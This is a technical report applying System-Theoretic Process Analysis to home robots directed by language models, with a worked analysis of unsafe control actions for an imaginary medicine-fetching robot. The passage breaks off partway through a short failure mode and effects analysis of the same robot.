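# STPA for home robots directed by language models: unsafe control actions, what they reveal and what the analysis costs

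## What STPA does, and what a language-model-directed home robot is

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out in advance how a machine or an organisation could cause harm. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from the idea that accidents are failures of control, in which someone or something gives a command that is wrong for the circumstances or fails to give one that is needed. STPA starts from commands, whereas most older methods of hazard analysis start from parts that break.

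A person asks a home robot for something in ordinary speech. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, turns the request into a sequence of steps, and other software turns the steps into movement. The model and the software can each work as their designers intended while the robot does something dangerous, which is the reason for trying STPA on such a machine.

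### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out STPA in a handbook for engineers who are new to it. The analyst first agrees with the system's stakeholders on which losses the analysis should prevent. A loss is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as an injury, a leak of private information or a failed mission. The analyst then derives hazards from the losses. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions.

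STPA separates hazards from losses according to what designers can influence. In Leveson and Thomas's example, radioactive material that escapes from a power station harms people only if the wind blows it towards them. Engineers can influence the escape but not the wind, so the escape is the hazard. "Brake failure" is not a hazard, because it refers to a part and a cause. "Aircraft in flight" is not one either, because although flight can end in a loss, it is what an aircraft is for. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, a requirement that rules the hazard out. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they keep a minimum distance.

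Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback in the system. A controller is anything that gives commands, human or machine. Its commands, called control actions, run down the page to whatever it controls, and feedback runs back up. Every controller also has a process model, which is the set of assumptions it uses about the thing it controls. A person holds these assumptions as a mental picture, and a machine holds them as stored or computed values.

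The analyst uses the process model to work out what feedback a controller needs. An aircraft's brake controller, for example, has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs wheel speed to detect the skid. If no arrow on the diagram carries wheel speed to the controller, the analyst has already found a flaw. A downward arrow means only that a controller can send a command, which may not be obeyed.

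In the third step the analyst takes every control action in turn and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. A control action in such a context is an unsafe control action (UCA). Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types:

1. The controller does not give the command, and its absence leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives the command, and the command leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
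4. The controller stops the command too soon or keeps it up too long. This type applies only to commands that last for some time.

They state that there is no fifth type. A command of the wrong size or in the wrong direction, such as braking too weakly or on one side only, belongs to the second type.

Their running example is the automatic brake of an airliner, which slows the wheels after landing. One of its UCAs, paraphrased, is that the automatic brake controller gives the brake command during a normal takeoff. A well-formed UCA has five parts, and this sentence contains four of them: the controller, the type (giving the command), the control action and the context. The fifth is a link to the hazards from the first step, which here are slowing down after the decision speed, beyond which the pilots should no longer abandon the takeoff, and accelerating too little during takeoff. On landing,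 the same command is needed, and the danger is that the controller never brakes, brakes too many seconds after touchdown, or stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The context in a UCA has to be the actual state of affairs, and beginners tend to get it wrong. Some write the outcome instead, for instance that the brake command results in a collision, which doesn't explain when braking is dangerous. Others write the controller's mistake, such as wrongly treating the aircraft as landing, but that is a cause, and analysts identify causes in the fourth step. Analysts list a UCA even when a safeguard against it already exists, since in the worst case the safeguard does not work. The procedure assigns no probabilities, so a list of UCAs doesn't show how often any of them would occur.

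The fourth step explains how each UCA could occur, and each explanation is called a loss scenario. Component failures enter the analysis at this late stage, as one type of cause among several. The controller may have broken down or lost power, its decision rule may be wrong, another controller may have sent it an unsafe command, or its process model may not match reality. For example, an aircraft's automatic brake could stay off after landing because the process model is wrong. The measured wheel speed can briefly reach zero while the anti-skid function is working, so the model shows the aircraft as stopped. On a wet runway, the wheels can slide over the water without spinning up, so the model shows the aircraft as still in the air. Other scenarios cover safe commands that are not carried out properly, as when the controller orders braking and the actuator does not respond.

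### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson and Thomas describe accidents in which, they argue, no part failed. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected the ground. By their account, the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect this, but the software's requirements did not include it, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

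In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in a crosswind, touching down so softly that the switches for sensing weight on the wheels did not respond. Without that signal, an interlock kept the thrust reversers, which redirect engine power to slow the aircraft, from deploying. The interlock is there to prevent pilots from deploying them in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and commanded high engine power. The aircraft accelerated and hit an embankment.

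A milder case occurred on Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The moving ferries triggered the device in rental cars parked aboard, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

In the opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson distinguishes component interaction accidents from component failure accidents. Software often contributes to component interaction accidents. A program that always does the same thing given the same inputs is perfectly reliable, but it is still unsafe if its requirements specify unsafe behaviour.

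The older practice is to divide a system into parts, study each alone and combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts operate independently, each behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system, feedback loops and other indirect interactions play no role, and the analyst can examine interactions in pairs. Older electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions. A robot that senses the effect of its own movements and corrects them consists largely of feedback loops, so it does not meet them even approximately.

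Leveson counts a part as failed only if it did not meet its requirements, so a weight switch that misses a landing because too little weight is on it has not failed. An engineer might well disagree. An analyst who counts every unwanted output as a failure can cover many such cases with a method that starts from parts, but must first think of the unwanted output, which takes knowledge of the context. The argument therefore shows that a search confined to broken parts will miss some accidents. Leveson and Thomas also make a stronger claim, that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more. That claim depends on the evaluations, and it comes from the method's developers.

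### FMEA, fault tree analysis and SHARD

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the simplest of the methods that start from a system's components. The analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail, then traces the effects of each failure. For example, if a gripper motor loses power, the fingers open and the cup falls.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event, such as a dropped cup, down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must occur together, and an OR gate joins failures of which any one is enough. If two independent failures have probabilities p and q, the event above an AND gate has probability pq, and the event above an OR gate has probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Leveson and Thomas object that this arithmetic assumes failures are random, and that software and people do not satisfy this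 assumption. Both FMEA and fault tree analysis are component-based methods.

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is related to HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, in which engineers ask what happens when a quantity in a plant deviates from its intended value. The SHARD analyst applies five guide words (omission, commission, early, late, value) to each step of a task or each flow of data. For the step "hand over the cup", the corresponding failures are that the robot does not hand over the cup, hands it over unasked, hands it over before the person is ready, hands it over after the person has given up waiting, or hands over the wrong cup.

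SHARD starts from a deviation in a step, whatever its origin, so it is not strictly a component-based method. Its guide words are also close to the UCA types. *An STPA Primer* nonetheless groups HAZOP with the older methods, because the analyst still follows a direct chain from cause to effect. Leveson and Thomas also caution that any search for deviations assumes the intended behaviour is safe.

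### From a spoken request to a moving arm

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The language model is the planner, which breaks a goal into parts, puts the actions in order and passes the plan to a low-level controller. The plan consists of skills, which are named actions the robot already has, such as MOVE_TO or PLACE_ON. The low-level controller is the software that turns a skill into motion. Below it are the robot's body and the home, which give no commands and are controlled by everything above them.

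| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| User | Requests, corrections, an order to stop | The robot's speech, lights and app; a view of the robot and the room |
| Planner | A sequence of skills | A description or camera image of the scene; word that a skill has succeeded or failed |
| Low-level controller | Target positions for the joints, motor commands | Joint positions, balance, touch, camera images |

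Designers do not always supply everything in the right-hand column. Leveson and Thomas say that decision rules commonly assume earlier commands have worked, and that this assumption is most relevant where no feedback could show otherwise. A planner that receives no feedback after "pick up the cup" may go on to "hand over the cup" with an empty gripper.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which nothing fails mechanically. A person tells the robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The planner outputs two skills, MOVE_TO(table) and PLACE_ON(knife, table). Both succeed, leaving the knife within the child's reach. A safe plan would be to open a drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer.

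In STPA terms, the first plan contains a UCA of the second type because the planner gives the command to place the knife on the table while a child is near. The same command is harmless when no child is near. An FMEA of the arm and gripper would find no fault. The result of a SHARD study would depend on how the analyst defines the intended step. The robot has not deviated if the step is "place the knife on the table", but if it is "put the knife somewhere safe", the table is a wrong value.

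### Home robots in late 2026

*Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian company Figure, describes these layers more fully than other makers' accounts do, but the humanoid robot it covers is not on sale. The top layer, System 2, interprets the scene and the spoken request and sets goals. It ran seven to nine times a second in the earlier version described in Figure's *Helix*. System 1 uses images from cameras in the head and palms, touch from the fingertips and the position of the body to produce targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, a trained neural network, keeps the robot balanced and drives the joints 1,000 times a second, using joint positions and the motion of the body as feedback. Figure says this network replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. System 2 corresponds to the planner, while Systems 1 and 0 share the work of the low-level controller.

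Helix complicates an STPA because its System 2 directs System 1 through "latents", strings of numbers whose meaning the networks learned in training, rather than through readable commands such as PLACE_ON(knife, table). Figure gives "Carry the bowls to the counter" as an example of what System 2 can specify. An analyst could label the arrow between the two layers with that instruction, but would have no direct way to check that the numbers mean the same thing.

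Figure showed a film of a robot with Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that there were no data on error rates or the number of attempts behind the film. Figure published a success rate for the successor, Helix 2.5, on 17 September 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported that the robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* noted that these are the company's own figures, without independent peer review.

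Households can order NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it at $20,000, or $499 a month, with deliveries planned for 2026 in the United States and from 2027 in other markets. The owner speaks a request or schedules a list of chores. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, a built-in language model handles conversation and a second model, Redwood AI, handles chores. NEO therefore has a language layer and a motion layer. The page does not describe what passes between them, so it is unclear whether the language model plans in Zhang and colleagues' sense or only passes on the owner's words.

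It is also unclear how many homes have a NEO. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reported in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* that the Californian factory was already producing robots, but Market Business News still described the delivery dates as company plans.

In China, PrimeBOT began handing over its Q1 and T1 personal robots on 1 October 2026 and has since built its 10,000th machine, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. The report does not cover how the robots turn words into movement, so it is unclear whether they have these layers.

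For a chore that NEO has not learned, the owner can book a remote "1X Expert". 1X calls this remote supervision, but SMARTmania describes an employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and drives the robot's movements. In an early press trial, a person drove every movement, and NEO needed more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the refrigerator. Because the expert commands the robot's movements, the expert is another controller, alongside the user, the planner and the low-level controller. Owners can also drive NEO with their own phone and headset, bypassing the planner and commanding movement directly.

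The remote operator also needs feedback, and the people in the room need to know who is controlling the robot. Lighted rings on NEO's head change colour while an operator is connected. The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras, and SMARTmania reports that 1X has promised to blur any people in the picture. Blurring protects privacy but removes detail about the people the robot could hit, so an analyst would have to ask whether the operator can still see enough to steer safely.

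The handover to the remote expert is less clear. According to SMARTmania, the owner schedules the session and lets the expert in by voice or phone. In an interview summarised in Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, described an operator who steps in when the autonomous model fails, which suggests that command changes in the middle of a task. Leveson and Thomas warn about control structures in which several controllers can send conflicting commands to one component and nothing detects or resolves the conflict. An STPA of NEO would have to establish whose command prevails when owner, expert and software disagree. Børnich also said that remote operation will "never" disappear, so the question will probably remain even as the robot becomes more capable.

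## A robot asked to bring medicine: its unsafe control actions

A person in an armchair asks a home robot to bring their medicine. The robot drives to a kitchen shelf and finds several boxes. The scenario comes from research on assistive robots, but the STPA below is original to this report, because there appears to be no published one that covers the user, the planner and the low-level controller together. The robot is imaginary, and nobody has checked the analysis against a real product.

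The analysis assumes a user who lives alone, takes several medicines a day, sees poorly and is unsteady on their feet. A daughter visits and sometimes gives them their tablets. It also assumes a robot with a wheeled base, a camera and one arm, with a gripper and a force sensor at the wrist. The robot brings the whole box and leaves the user to take out the tablets.

Mistakes with medicine at home are sometimes fatal without a robot. Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission*, examined 115,071 errors that callers reported to United States poison centres between 2000 and 2024 and that were associated with a hospital admission. Where the location was known, 96% happened in a home. People over 69 had the highest rate, with 55 admissions per million in 2024 against 21 per million for the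 whole population. Across all ages, 745 people died. The true numbers are higher, because not everyone calls a poison centre. These figures can't predict how a robot would perform, but they show which mistakes people already make in the task it would help with.

### Losses and hazards

The people with a stake in this robot include the user, the daughter, the doctor, the pharmacist and the manufacturer. The analysis assumes that they agree on three losses:

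- L-1: A person suffers an injury.
- L-2: A person comes to harm through medicine, because they take the wrong one, too much or too little.
- L-3: The user loses their say over what happens in their own home.

The last of these involves no injury, but someone who depends on a robot for daily care may well refuse to use one that ignores them when they change their mind.

Six hazards follow from the losses:

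- H-1: The robot strikes, presses on or traps a person (L-1).
- H-2: A person who relies on the robot for balance loses that support (L-1).
- H-3: The robot gives a person medicine that they should not take at that time (L-2).
- H-4: A person does not get a medicine that is due (L-2).
- H-5: Medicine falls, or lies where nobody is in charge of it (L-1, L-2).
- H-6: The robot carries on with a task that the user has withdrawn (L-1, L-3).

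Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list at most about seven to ten hazards. H-5 does not specify a cause, so it covers both a box the robot drops and one it leaves on the kitchen counter.

Inverting the hazards gives constraints that are in tension. Under H-3 the robot must not hand over medicine that the person should not take, and under H-4 it must not leave them without medicine that is due. A robot that refused every request would satisfy the first constraint but break the second. *Medication safety in family caregiving of older adults*, which reports on visits to families caring for an older relative, shows that the second matters. It records 34 omitted doses, 18 that the carer failed to give and 16 that the relative failed to take. It also records 20 doses of the wrong size, eight of them too large. These counts come from a small group of families and don't show which errors did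 more harm.

Some constraints apply after a hazard has occurred. For example, if the robot has handed over medicine that is not due, someone must find out in time to prevent or treat the harm. The user may be the only person in the house, so a designer would have to decide who that person should be.

### The control structure

The user is at the top of the control structure and has three control actions: making a request, answering a question and ordering a stop. Requests and answers go to the planner. The stop goes straight to the low-level controller, so it does not have to wait for the language model. A command may skip a level like this, as when airline pilots brake by hand and bypass the automatic system.

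The planner has four control actions: go to a place, pick up an object, hand the object over, and cancel the task. The low-level controller has three: drive the base, move the arm, and open or close the gripper. Below it are the robot's body, the boxes and the room.

The user is at the top of the control structure as the highest controller, and also at the bottom as part of what the lowest controller acts on, because the arm can hit them and the base can knock them over. A designer who draws the user only at the top will tend to plan for what the user says and forget that the robot also needs to detect whether the user is awake, standing, leaning on it or holding the box.

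The controllers receive the feedback already listed for robots of this kind. The low-level controller also receives wheel speeds and wrist forces, and the user can see the box that the robot holds out.

The user's "yes" answers a question, but it counts as a command here rather than feedback because it settles which medicine the robot will deliver. Leveson and Thomas distinguish commands from feedback by purpose and authority. A controller gives commands to reach a goal and has authority over whatever receives them. They add that confusing the two usually changes little, because the fourth step looks for missing and late feedback and leads to the same scenarios.

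The analyst next uses each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. If the planner is responsible for bringing the right medicine at the right time, its process model must include what the doctor has prescribed, which box contains which medicine, the time of day, and what the user has already taken. The camera can supply an image of the boxes, and the robot has a clock. But no arrow in the structure carries the prescription or the doses taken, and the analyst can find this gap before considering any unsafe commands.

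### Ten commands and four types

Ten control actions and four types of unsafe control action (UCA) make a grid of 40 cells. Each row gives a controller and its command, each column gives a type, and each filled cell adds the context and hazard that complete the UCA. The rest of the analysis follows up the eight numbered UCAs.

| Controller and command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
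|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: make a request | A dose is due (H-4) | The medicine belongs to someone else (H-3) | So late that the next dose is nearly due (H-3) | Not applicable |
| User: answer a question | The robot has asked which box to bring and a dose is due (H-4) | UCA 1: approves a box whose label they cannot read (H-3) | Before the robot has shown all the matching boxes (H-3) | Not applicable |
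| User: order a stop | UCA 2: the arm is pressing on them (H-1) | They are leaning on the moving base (H-2) | After the arm has trapped their hand (H-1) | Not applicable |
| Planner: go to a place | A dose is due and the medicine is in another room (H-4) | A person is lying on the only route (H-1) | Before the user has let go of the robot (H-2) | Not applicable |
| Planner: pick up an object | The user has chosen a box that is due (H-4) | UCA 3: several boxes match and the user has not chosen (H-3) | Before the robot has come to rest at the shelf, so that it knocks boxes down (H-5) | Not applicable |
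| Planner: hand it over | The robot holds a medicine that is due and the user is ready (H-4) | UCA 4: the user has taken today's dose (H-3) | UCA 6: before the user is awake and upright (H-3, H-5) | Not applicable |
| Planner: cancel | UCA 5: the user has withdrawn the request (H-6) | A dose is due and the user still wants it (H-4) | After the user has withdrawn the request and the robot has delivered the box (H-6) | Not applicable |
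| Low-level controller: drive the base | The base has pinned the user against furniture and must back away (H-1) | A foot is in front of the wheels (H-1) | Before a user who means to walk with the robot has a firm hold (H-2) | UCA 8: stops while the user is leaning on the robot (H-2) |
| Low-level controller: move the arm | The arm is pressing on the user and must draw back (H-1) | The user's face is in its path (H-1) | Before the base has stopped beside the user (H-1) | Keeps extending after it has touched the user (H-1) |
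| Low-level controller: open or close the gripper | Does not open when the user holds the box and is pulling on it (H-2) | Closes while the user's finger is between the jaws (H-1) | UCA 7: opens before the user holds the box (H-5) | Not applicable |

Eight cells in the last column are empty because their commands have no duration. The planner's order to hand over a box is a single message, even though the movement takes several seconds. If the movement goes on too long, the analyst finds the problem under "cancel", as a command that came late or never came. Whether a cell is empty depends on the design. If the stop button worked only while the user held it down, stop would be a continuous command, and the analyst would have to add the case in which the user lets go while the arm is still pressing on them.

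Each of the other 32 cells contains one context, but there is no reason to think it is the only one. For example, the order to go to a place is also dangerous when a toddler is sitting behind the robot. The number of contexts an analyst can consider depends largely on the labour available.

Analysts next invert each UCA to get a constraint on the controller. The right-hand column below adds the information the controller would need to comply.

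| UCA | Constraint | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user must not approve a box unless they can tell which medicine it is | The label, in a form this user can take in |
| 2 | The user must order a stop when the arm presses on them | How to stop the robot from where they are |
| 3 | The planner must not order a pick-up while several boxes match and the user has not chosen | How many boxes match, and what the user chose |
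| 4 | The planner must not order a handover if the user has taken today's dose | Everything the user has taken today |
| 5 | The planner must cancel the task when the user withdraws the request | What the user says while the robot is in another room |
| 6 | The planner must not order a handover until the user is awake and upright | The user's posture and whether their eyes are open |
| 7 | The low-level controller must not open the gripper until the user holds the box | Whether the user's hand can carry the box |
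| 8 | The low-level controller must not stop the base abruptly while the user leans on it | How much of the user's weight rests on the robot |

Up to this point, STPA treats people like machines, so the constraints in the first and second rows are odd. No designer can program the user to order a stop or to refuse a box they cannot read. These constraints are useful only as requirements on the robot, which must make it possible for the user to do these things and remain safe when the user does not.

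### Several boxes and one approval

In UCA 1, the user approves a box whose label they cannot read, so they have no way to tell whether it is the right one.

People do mix up their medicines. Among the hospital cases for which Nuguri and colleagues had a description of the error, 16.7% involved taking or giving the wrong medicine, and a further 11.2% involved taking or giving someone else's. In *Therapeutic errors involving diabetes medications reported to United States poison centers*, 30.6% of about 157,600 reported errors involved the wrong medicine. These figures don't measure how many people had failed to read a label.

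Poor eyesight is only one reason a person might be unable to read a medicine label. Some people have little or no ability to read, and brighter light and larger print would be of little use to them. *Self-administration medication errors at home and its predictors* covers 276 such older adults, all of whom took several medicines. In six months, 69.2% of them made at least one error. The most common was forgetting to take a medicine, which no label would prevent, but 10.9% had taken out-of-date medicine.

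To explain how a human controller comes to give an unsafe command, analysts commonly look at poor feedback, a wrong mental picture of the system, and faulty information from outside, according to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026). All three can occur together in a loss scenario for UCA 1:

*The doctor has lowered the dose of the user's blood-pressure tablets, and the new tablets come in a box of a different colour. Nobody has told the user to expect this. An old box of the stronger tablets is still on the shelf. The robot picks it up, holds it out in a dim room and asks, "Is this the one?" The user cannot read the label, but the colour is familiar, and they suppose that the robot has read it. They say yes and take a tablet that is too strong.*

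Having the robot read the label aloud helps a user who cannot see it, but the user is then approving the planner's reading of the box. If the planner has misread 5 milligrams as 50, or has described the wrong box, the user cannot tell. The constraint therefore has to go further than the one in the table: *the robot must tell the user the name, strength and purpose of the medicine in a form they can take in, and must confirm what the box contains by some means that does not depend on the planner's reading.* The robot could, for example, scan the barcode and check it against the current prescription. Leveson and Thomas recommend leaving the particular solution out of such a constraint, because naming one too early can hide a better one.

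UCA 3 covers the same moment from the planner's side, when the planner orders a pick-up although several boxes match the request and the user has not chosen between them. A language model can easily produce this command, because "bring me my tablets" sounds like a complete instruction and picking up the nearest box is a plausible next step. Tests are needed to measure how often real models make such mistakes.

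The two UCAs make each other worse. The planner selects a box without asking, assuming that the user will correct a wrong choice. The user sees only one box, assumes the robot had a reason for bringing it, and approves. The planner then records the approval as the user's choice and orders the handover. Each controller has relied on the other, and neither has compared the label with the prescription, though both appear to have checked the box.

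To illustrate how much protection this removes, suppose the planner picks the wrong box one time in ten, and a user who checks the box misses the mistake one time in ten. If the two errors were independent, the user would accept a wrong box one time in a hundred. If the user approves whatever the robot brings, that rises to one time in ten, the planner's own error rate. STPA directs the analyst to what each controller assumes about the others, and these assumptions are what make the errors dependent.

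Fixing one side partly helps the other. If the planner said, "I can see three boxes. Which do you want?", a user who could not read the labels would at least learn that there was a choice, and could phone the daughter. An analyst who examined the planner and the user separately could easily mistake each one's reliance on the other for a safeguard.

### A dose that nobody has recorded

In UCA 4, the planner orders a handover when the user has already taken today's dose. This can occur even when the robot has the right box. Taking a medicine twice by mistake accounted for 13.9% of the hospital cases in the data of Nuguri and colleagues and for 29.1% of the errors with diabetes medicines. Doses taken too close together were involved in 82 of the 745 deaths.

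A loss scenario for this UCA needs no misreading and no faulty part:

*At eight in the morning the daughter gives the user a tablet, puts the box back on the shelf and leaves. At ten the user has forgotten this and asks the robot for the tablet. Only one box matches, its label is correct, and the user confirms it. The planner's record shows that the robot has delivered nothing today. The planner orders the handover, and the user takes a second dose.*

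None of the three controllers has the information that would prevent this. The user has forgotten. The planner records only the robot's own deliveries, not tablets that the user fetched or the daughter gave, and the camera shows a closed box that looks the same at ten as it did at eight. The low-level controller measures forces and positions, which are irrelevant here. The daughter knows, but she is not in the control structure and the robot gets no feedback from her.

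Leveson and Thomas list several ways a process model can go wrong: the information may be incorrect, it may arrive late, or the controller may misinterpret it. In this case, the information the controller needs does not exist anywhere in the design, so a better camera or a more capable language model would not supply it. A more capable language model could still detect that the information is missing and request it.

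A safety check placed before the planner can have the same gap. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, which examines a spoken or written command before the robot makes a plan. A language model receives four inputs: the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a statement of what the robot can do. It checks the task, the environment and the user in turn for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. None of the four inputs is a record of doses, although a designer could add one to the user profile, which already contains properties such as age group and limits on mobility. SafeGate also passes on a list of unknowns with the hazards, so it might report that it has no information about today's dose, but somebody would still have to provide that information.

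The constraint in the table can now be more exact: *the planner must not order the handover of a medicine unless a record of doses from every source shows that one is due; if the record has a gap, the robot must first get the answer from someone who knows.* While the robot waits for an answer, the user may miss a dose that is due. Whether it is better to take or miss a doubtful dose depends on the medicine. A doctor or pharmacist should decide that in advance, since a language model with only the request and a picture of the shelf has no sound basis for the decision.

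Nuguri and colleagues recommend physical or digital logs of when people take their medicines, among other aids for older adults. A log would give the planner feedback that it now lacks, but it would also change the control structure, so the analyst would have to return to the second step. The daughter would become a source of information for the planner. If she forgot an entry, the planner would receive a wrong record and could order the same second dose with more apparent justification than before. The robot could make entries itself, but it can more easily detect that it has handed over a box than that the user has swallowed a tablet.

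UCA 5 can also lead to a double dose. While the robot is in the kitchen, the user calls out, "Never mind, I've found them," but the planner does not cancel the task, and the robot returns with a box from the shelf. If the user has meanwhile taken a tablet from the box they found, the planner's next command is a handover after today's dose. The microphone may have been too far away, or the planner may process speech only when a skill has ended, in which case this could happen even if the robot detected every word.

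Cancelling the task can also lead to hazard H-5, because a robot that simply stops may leave the medicine on the counter. *Medication safety in family caregiving of older adults* describes a family that kept sleeping pills on the top shelf of a kitchen cupboard. The relative they cared for used a ladder to reach the pills, apparently took too many, and spent two weeks in hospital. The family then got a locked cabinet. A robot that can reach a high shelf removes the protection that the height was supposed to give, even when it carries out an ordinary request correctly. An analyst would therefore need to find out which safeguards in the home depend on the user being unable to reach something.

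### Letting go of the box

In UCA 6 the planner orders the handover before the user is awake and upright. Suppose the user asks for the medicine from bed and then dozes off. When the robot reaches the bedside, every skill has succeeded, so the planner has received only positive feedback, but none of it describes the user's state. The box may fall onto the bed, or the user may wake just enough to swallow a tablet lying down. To meet the constraint, the planner needs an image of the user or an answer from them after the robot has arrived, because the original request is too old to serve as evidence of their state.

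In UCA 7, a few seconds later, the low-level controller opens the gripper before the user holds the box. Experiments by robot designers show why this handover is difficult.

In a common design, the robot releases the object when the person pulls on it. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, tested this design with 68 people who had never handled the robot. The gripper opened when the force sensor at the wrist measured a pull of 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. Without a pull that strong, it opened ten seconds after the robot asked the person to take the object. Some people pulled within three seconds of touching the object. Others held it cautiously and pulled harder once they noticed that the robot had not let go. A third group held on without pulling hard enough, and some of them told the robot to release the object. The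 robot did not respond to what they said, so they had to wait for the timer.

The timer can cause UCA 7 because it opens the gripper whether or not anyone has hold of the object. Nothing fell in the experiment when the timer ran out, because the gripper had a large base that supported the object from below. On a home robot with an ordinary gripper, a controller following the same rule exactly would drop the box in front of a user who had fallen asleep or never reached out. Removing the timer would not be enough, because a person with a weak grip might never pull hard enough to open the gripper, and one who pulled with their whole body could lose their balance when it opened.

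Khanna and colleagues also found that, over repeated handovers, 48 of the 68 people changed how they took objects, and 27 of them switched between pulling the object and merely holding it. A rule that suits a person on the first day may therefore not suit them a week later.

A loss scenario for UCA 7 follows from a different weakness in force sensing:

*The user reaches for the box and the back of their hand brushes it from below. The sensor at the wrist registers that the load has become lighter. The low-level controller's rule treats a lighter load as a sign that the user has taken the weight, and the gripper opens. The box falls to the floor. The user bends down to pick it up and loses their balance.*

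The sensor in this scenario works correctly, but its reading has two possible explanations. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) shows that a firm grasp and an accidental touch can produce force signals that the robot cannot tell apart. If the robot only lowers the object slightly, a hand gripping it and a hand that is merely underneath both push back.

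In their solution, the robot makes small movements up and down and measures how the hand responds. A firm grasp resists in both directions, whereas a hand touching the object from below resists only the downward movement. They describe the response with two straight lines. If u is the vertical speed at which the robot tries to move the object and f is the force from the hand, then f = w₁u for upward movement and f = w₂u for downward movement. When the hand only touches the object from below, w₁ is close to zero.

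The robot estimates both numbers 200 times a second from its latest 200 measurements, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It chooses movements that will reduce the uncertainty. It opens the gripper only if, at a 99% confidence level, the hand could support half the object's weight and push with 0.5 newtons both upwards and downwards.

In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, this method succeeded in 97.5% of handovers. Li and colleagues report that this was over 30% higher than two simpler rules, one that opened the gripper when the load became lighter and one that opened it when the force changed by more than a set amount. The method does not cover soft objects, such as a pouch of tablets, and friction can make a strong sideways push look like a firm grasp. About one handover in 40 still failed. If that rate held in the home, a person who took medicine twice a day would have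 a failed handover about every 20 days, although not every failure would necessarily be a dropped box.

The constraint for UCA 7 is that *the low-level controller must not open the gripper until it has evidence that the user can carry the box without the robot.* Probing movements are one way to get this evidence. The opposite error in the grid, a gripper that stays closed while the user pulls, needs its own constraint. A designer who raises the required confidence to prevent dropped boxes will probably make the robot slower to let go.

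### Stopping the robot

The remaining two UCAs concern the robot touching the user's body. In UCA 2, the user does not order a stop while the arm is pressing on them. The stop button may be out of reach, the arm may have pinned the hand that would press it, or the user may be too frightened to speak. They may also expect the robot to draw back by itself. A limit on the arm's force would not be enough, since the designers might have set it too high for a frail person. The designers must ensure that the user can order a stop from any position in which the arm can press on them, and that the arm yields even if no order comes.

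A stop order can fail even when the user gives it in time. Suppose the user says "stop" and the robot's software passes the word to the planner as ordinary speech. The planner handles it only after the current skill ends, and the arm keeps pressing until then. The user's command was safe and well timed, so it was not a UCA, but the robot did not carry it out. This is why the control structure above sends the stop directly to the low-level controller. A spoken stop will follow that route only if some part of the software recognises the word without the language model.

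In UCA 8, the reverse case, stopping causes the harm. The user has stood up and is walking back to the armchair with one hand on the robot. A slipper on the floor appears in the camera image, and the low-level controller stops the base at once. The user keeps moving forward and falls. An unsteady person will take hold of whatever is beside them, even if the manufacturer never intended the robot as a walking aid. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that people will behave as the designers expect.

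If the user is leaning on the robot's base, a sudden stop can make them fall, even if they ordered it themselves, as the grid shows in the row for the stop command. Engineers often treat a stationary robot as safe, which is usually right when nobody is touching it. The low-level controller could slow the base gradually if it detected the user's weight, but the robot in this example has a force sensor only at the wrist. The base also has to stop immediately if it is about to run over the user's foot, and the controller cannot distinguish the two situations without feedback about both the foot and the weight.

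## The same robot under failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the medicine robot's parts instead of its commands. The short FMEA below is original to this report, like the STPA, and also records how someone could detect each failure. It adds the assumption that the imaginary robot's language model runs on a remote computer, which the robot reaches over the home's internet connection.

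| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Picks up no sound | The robot receives no requests, answers or spoken stop orders, and carries on with its current task | The robot plays a tone and checks that the microphone registers it |
| Camera | Image freezes | The robot steers by an old picture and may hit a person | The robot moves and the image does not change |
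| Planner software | Crashes during a task | The robot waits in the kitchen with the box, and the dose is late | The low-level controller receives no message within a set time |
| Network link | Connection drops | The user's words do not reach the planner, and the robot completes the last skill it received | The robot gets no reply to a regular test message |
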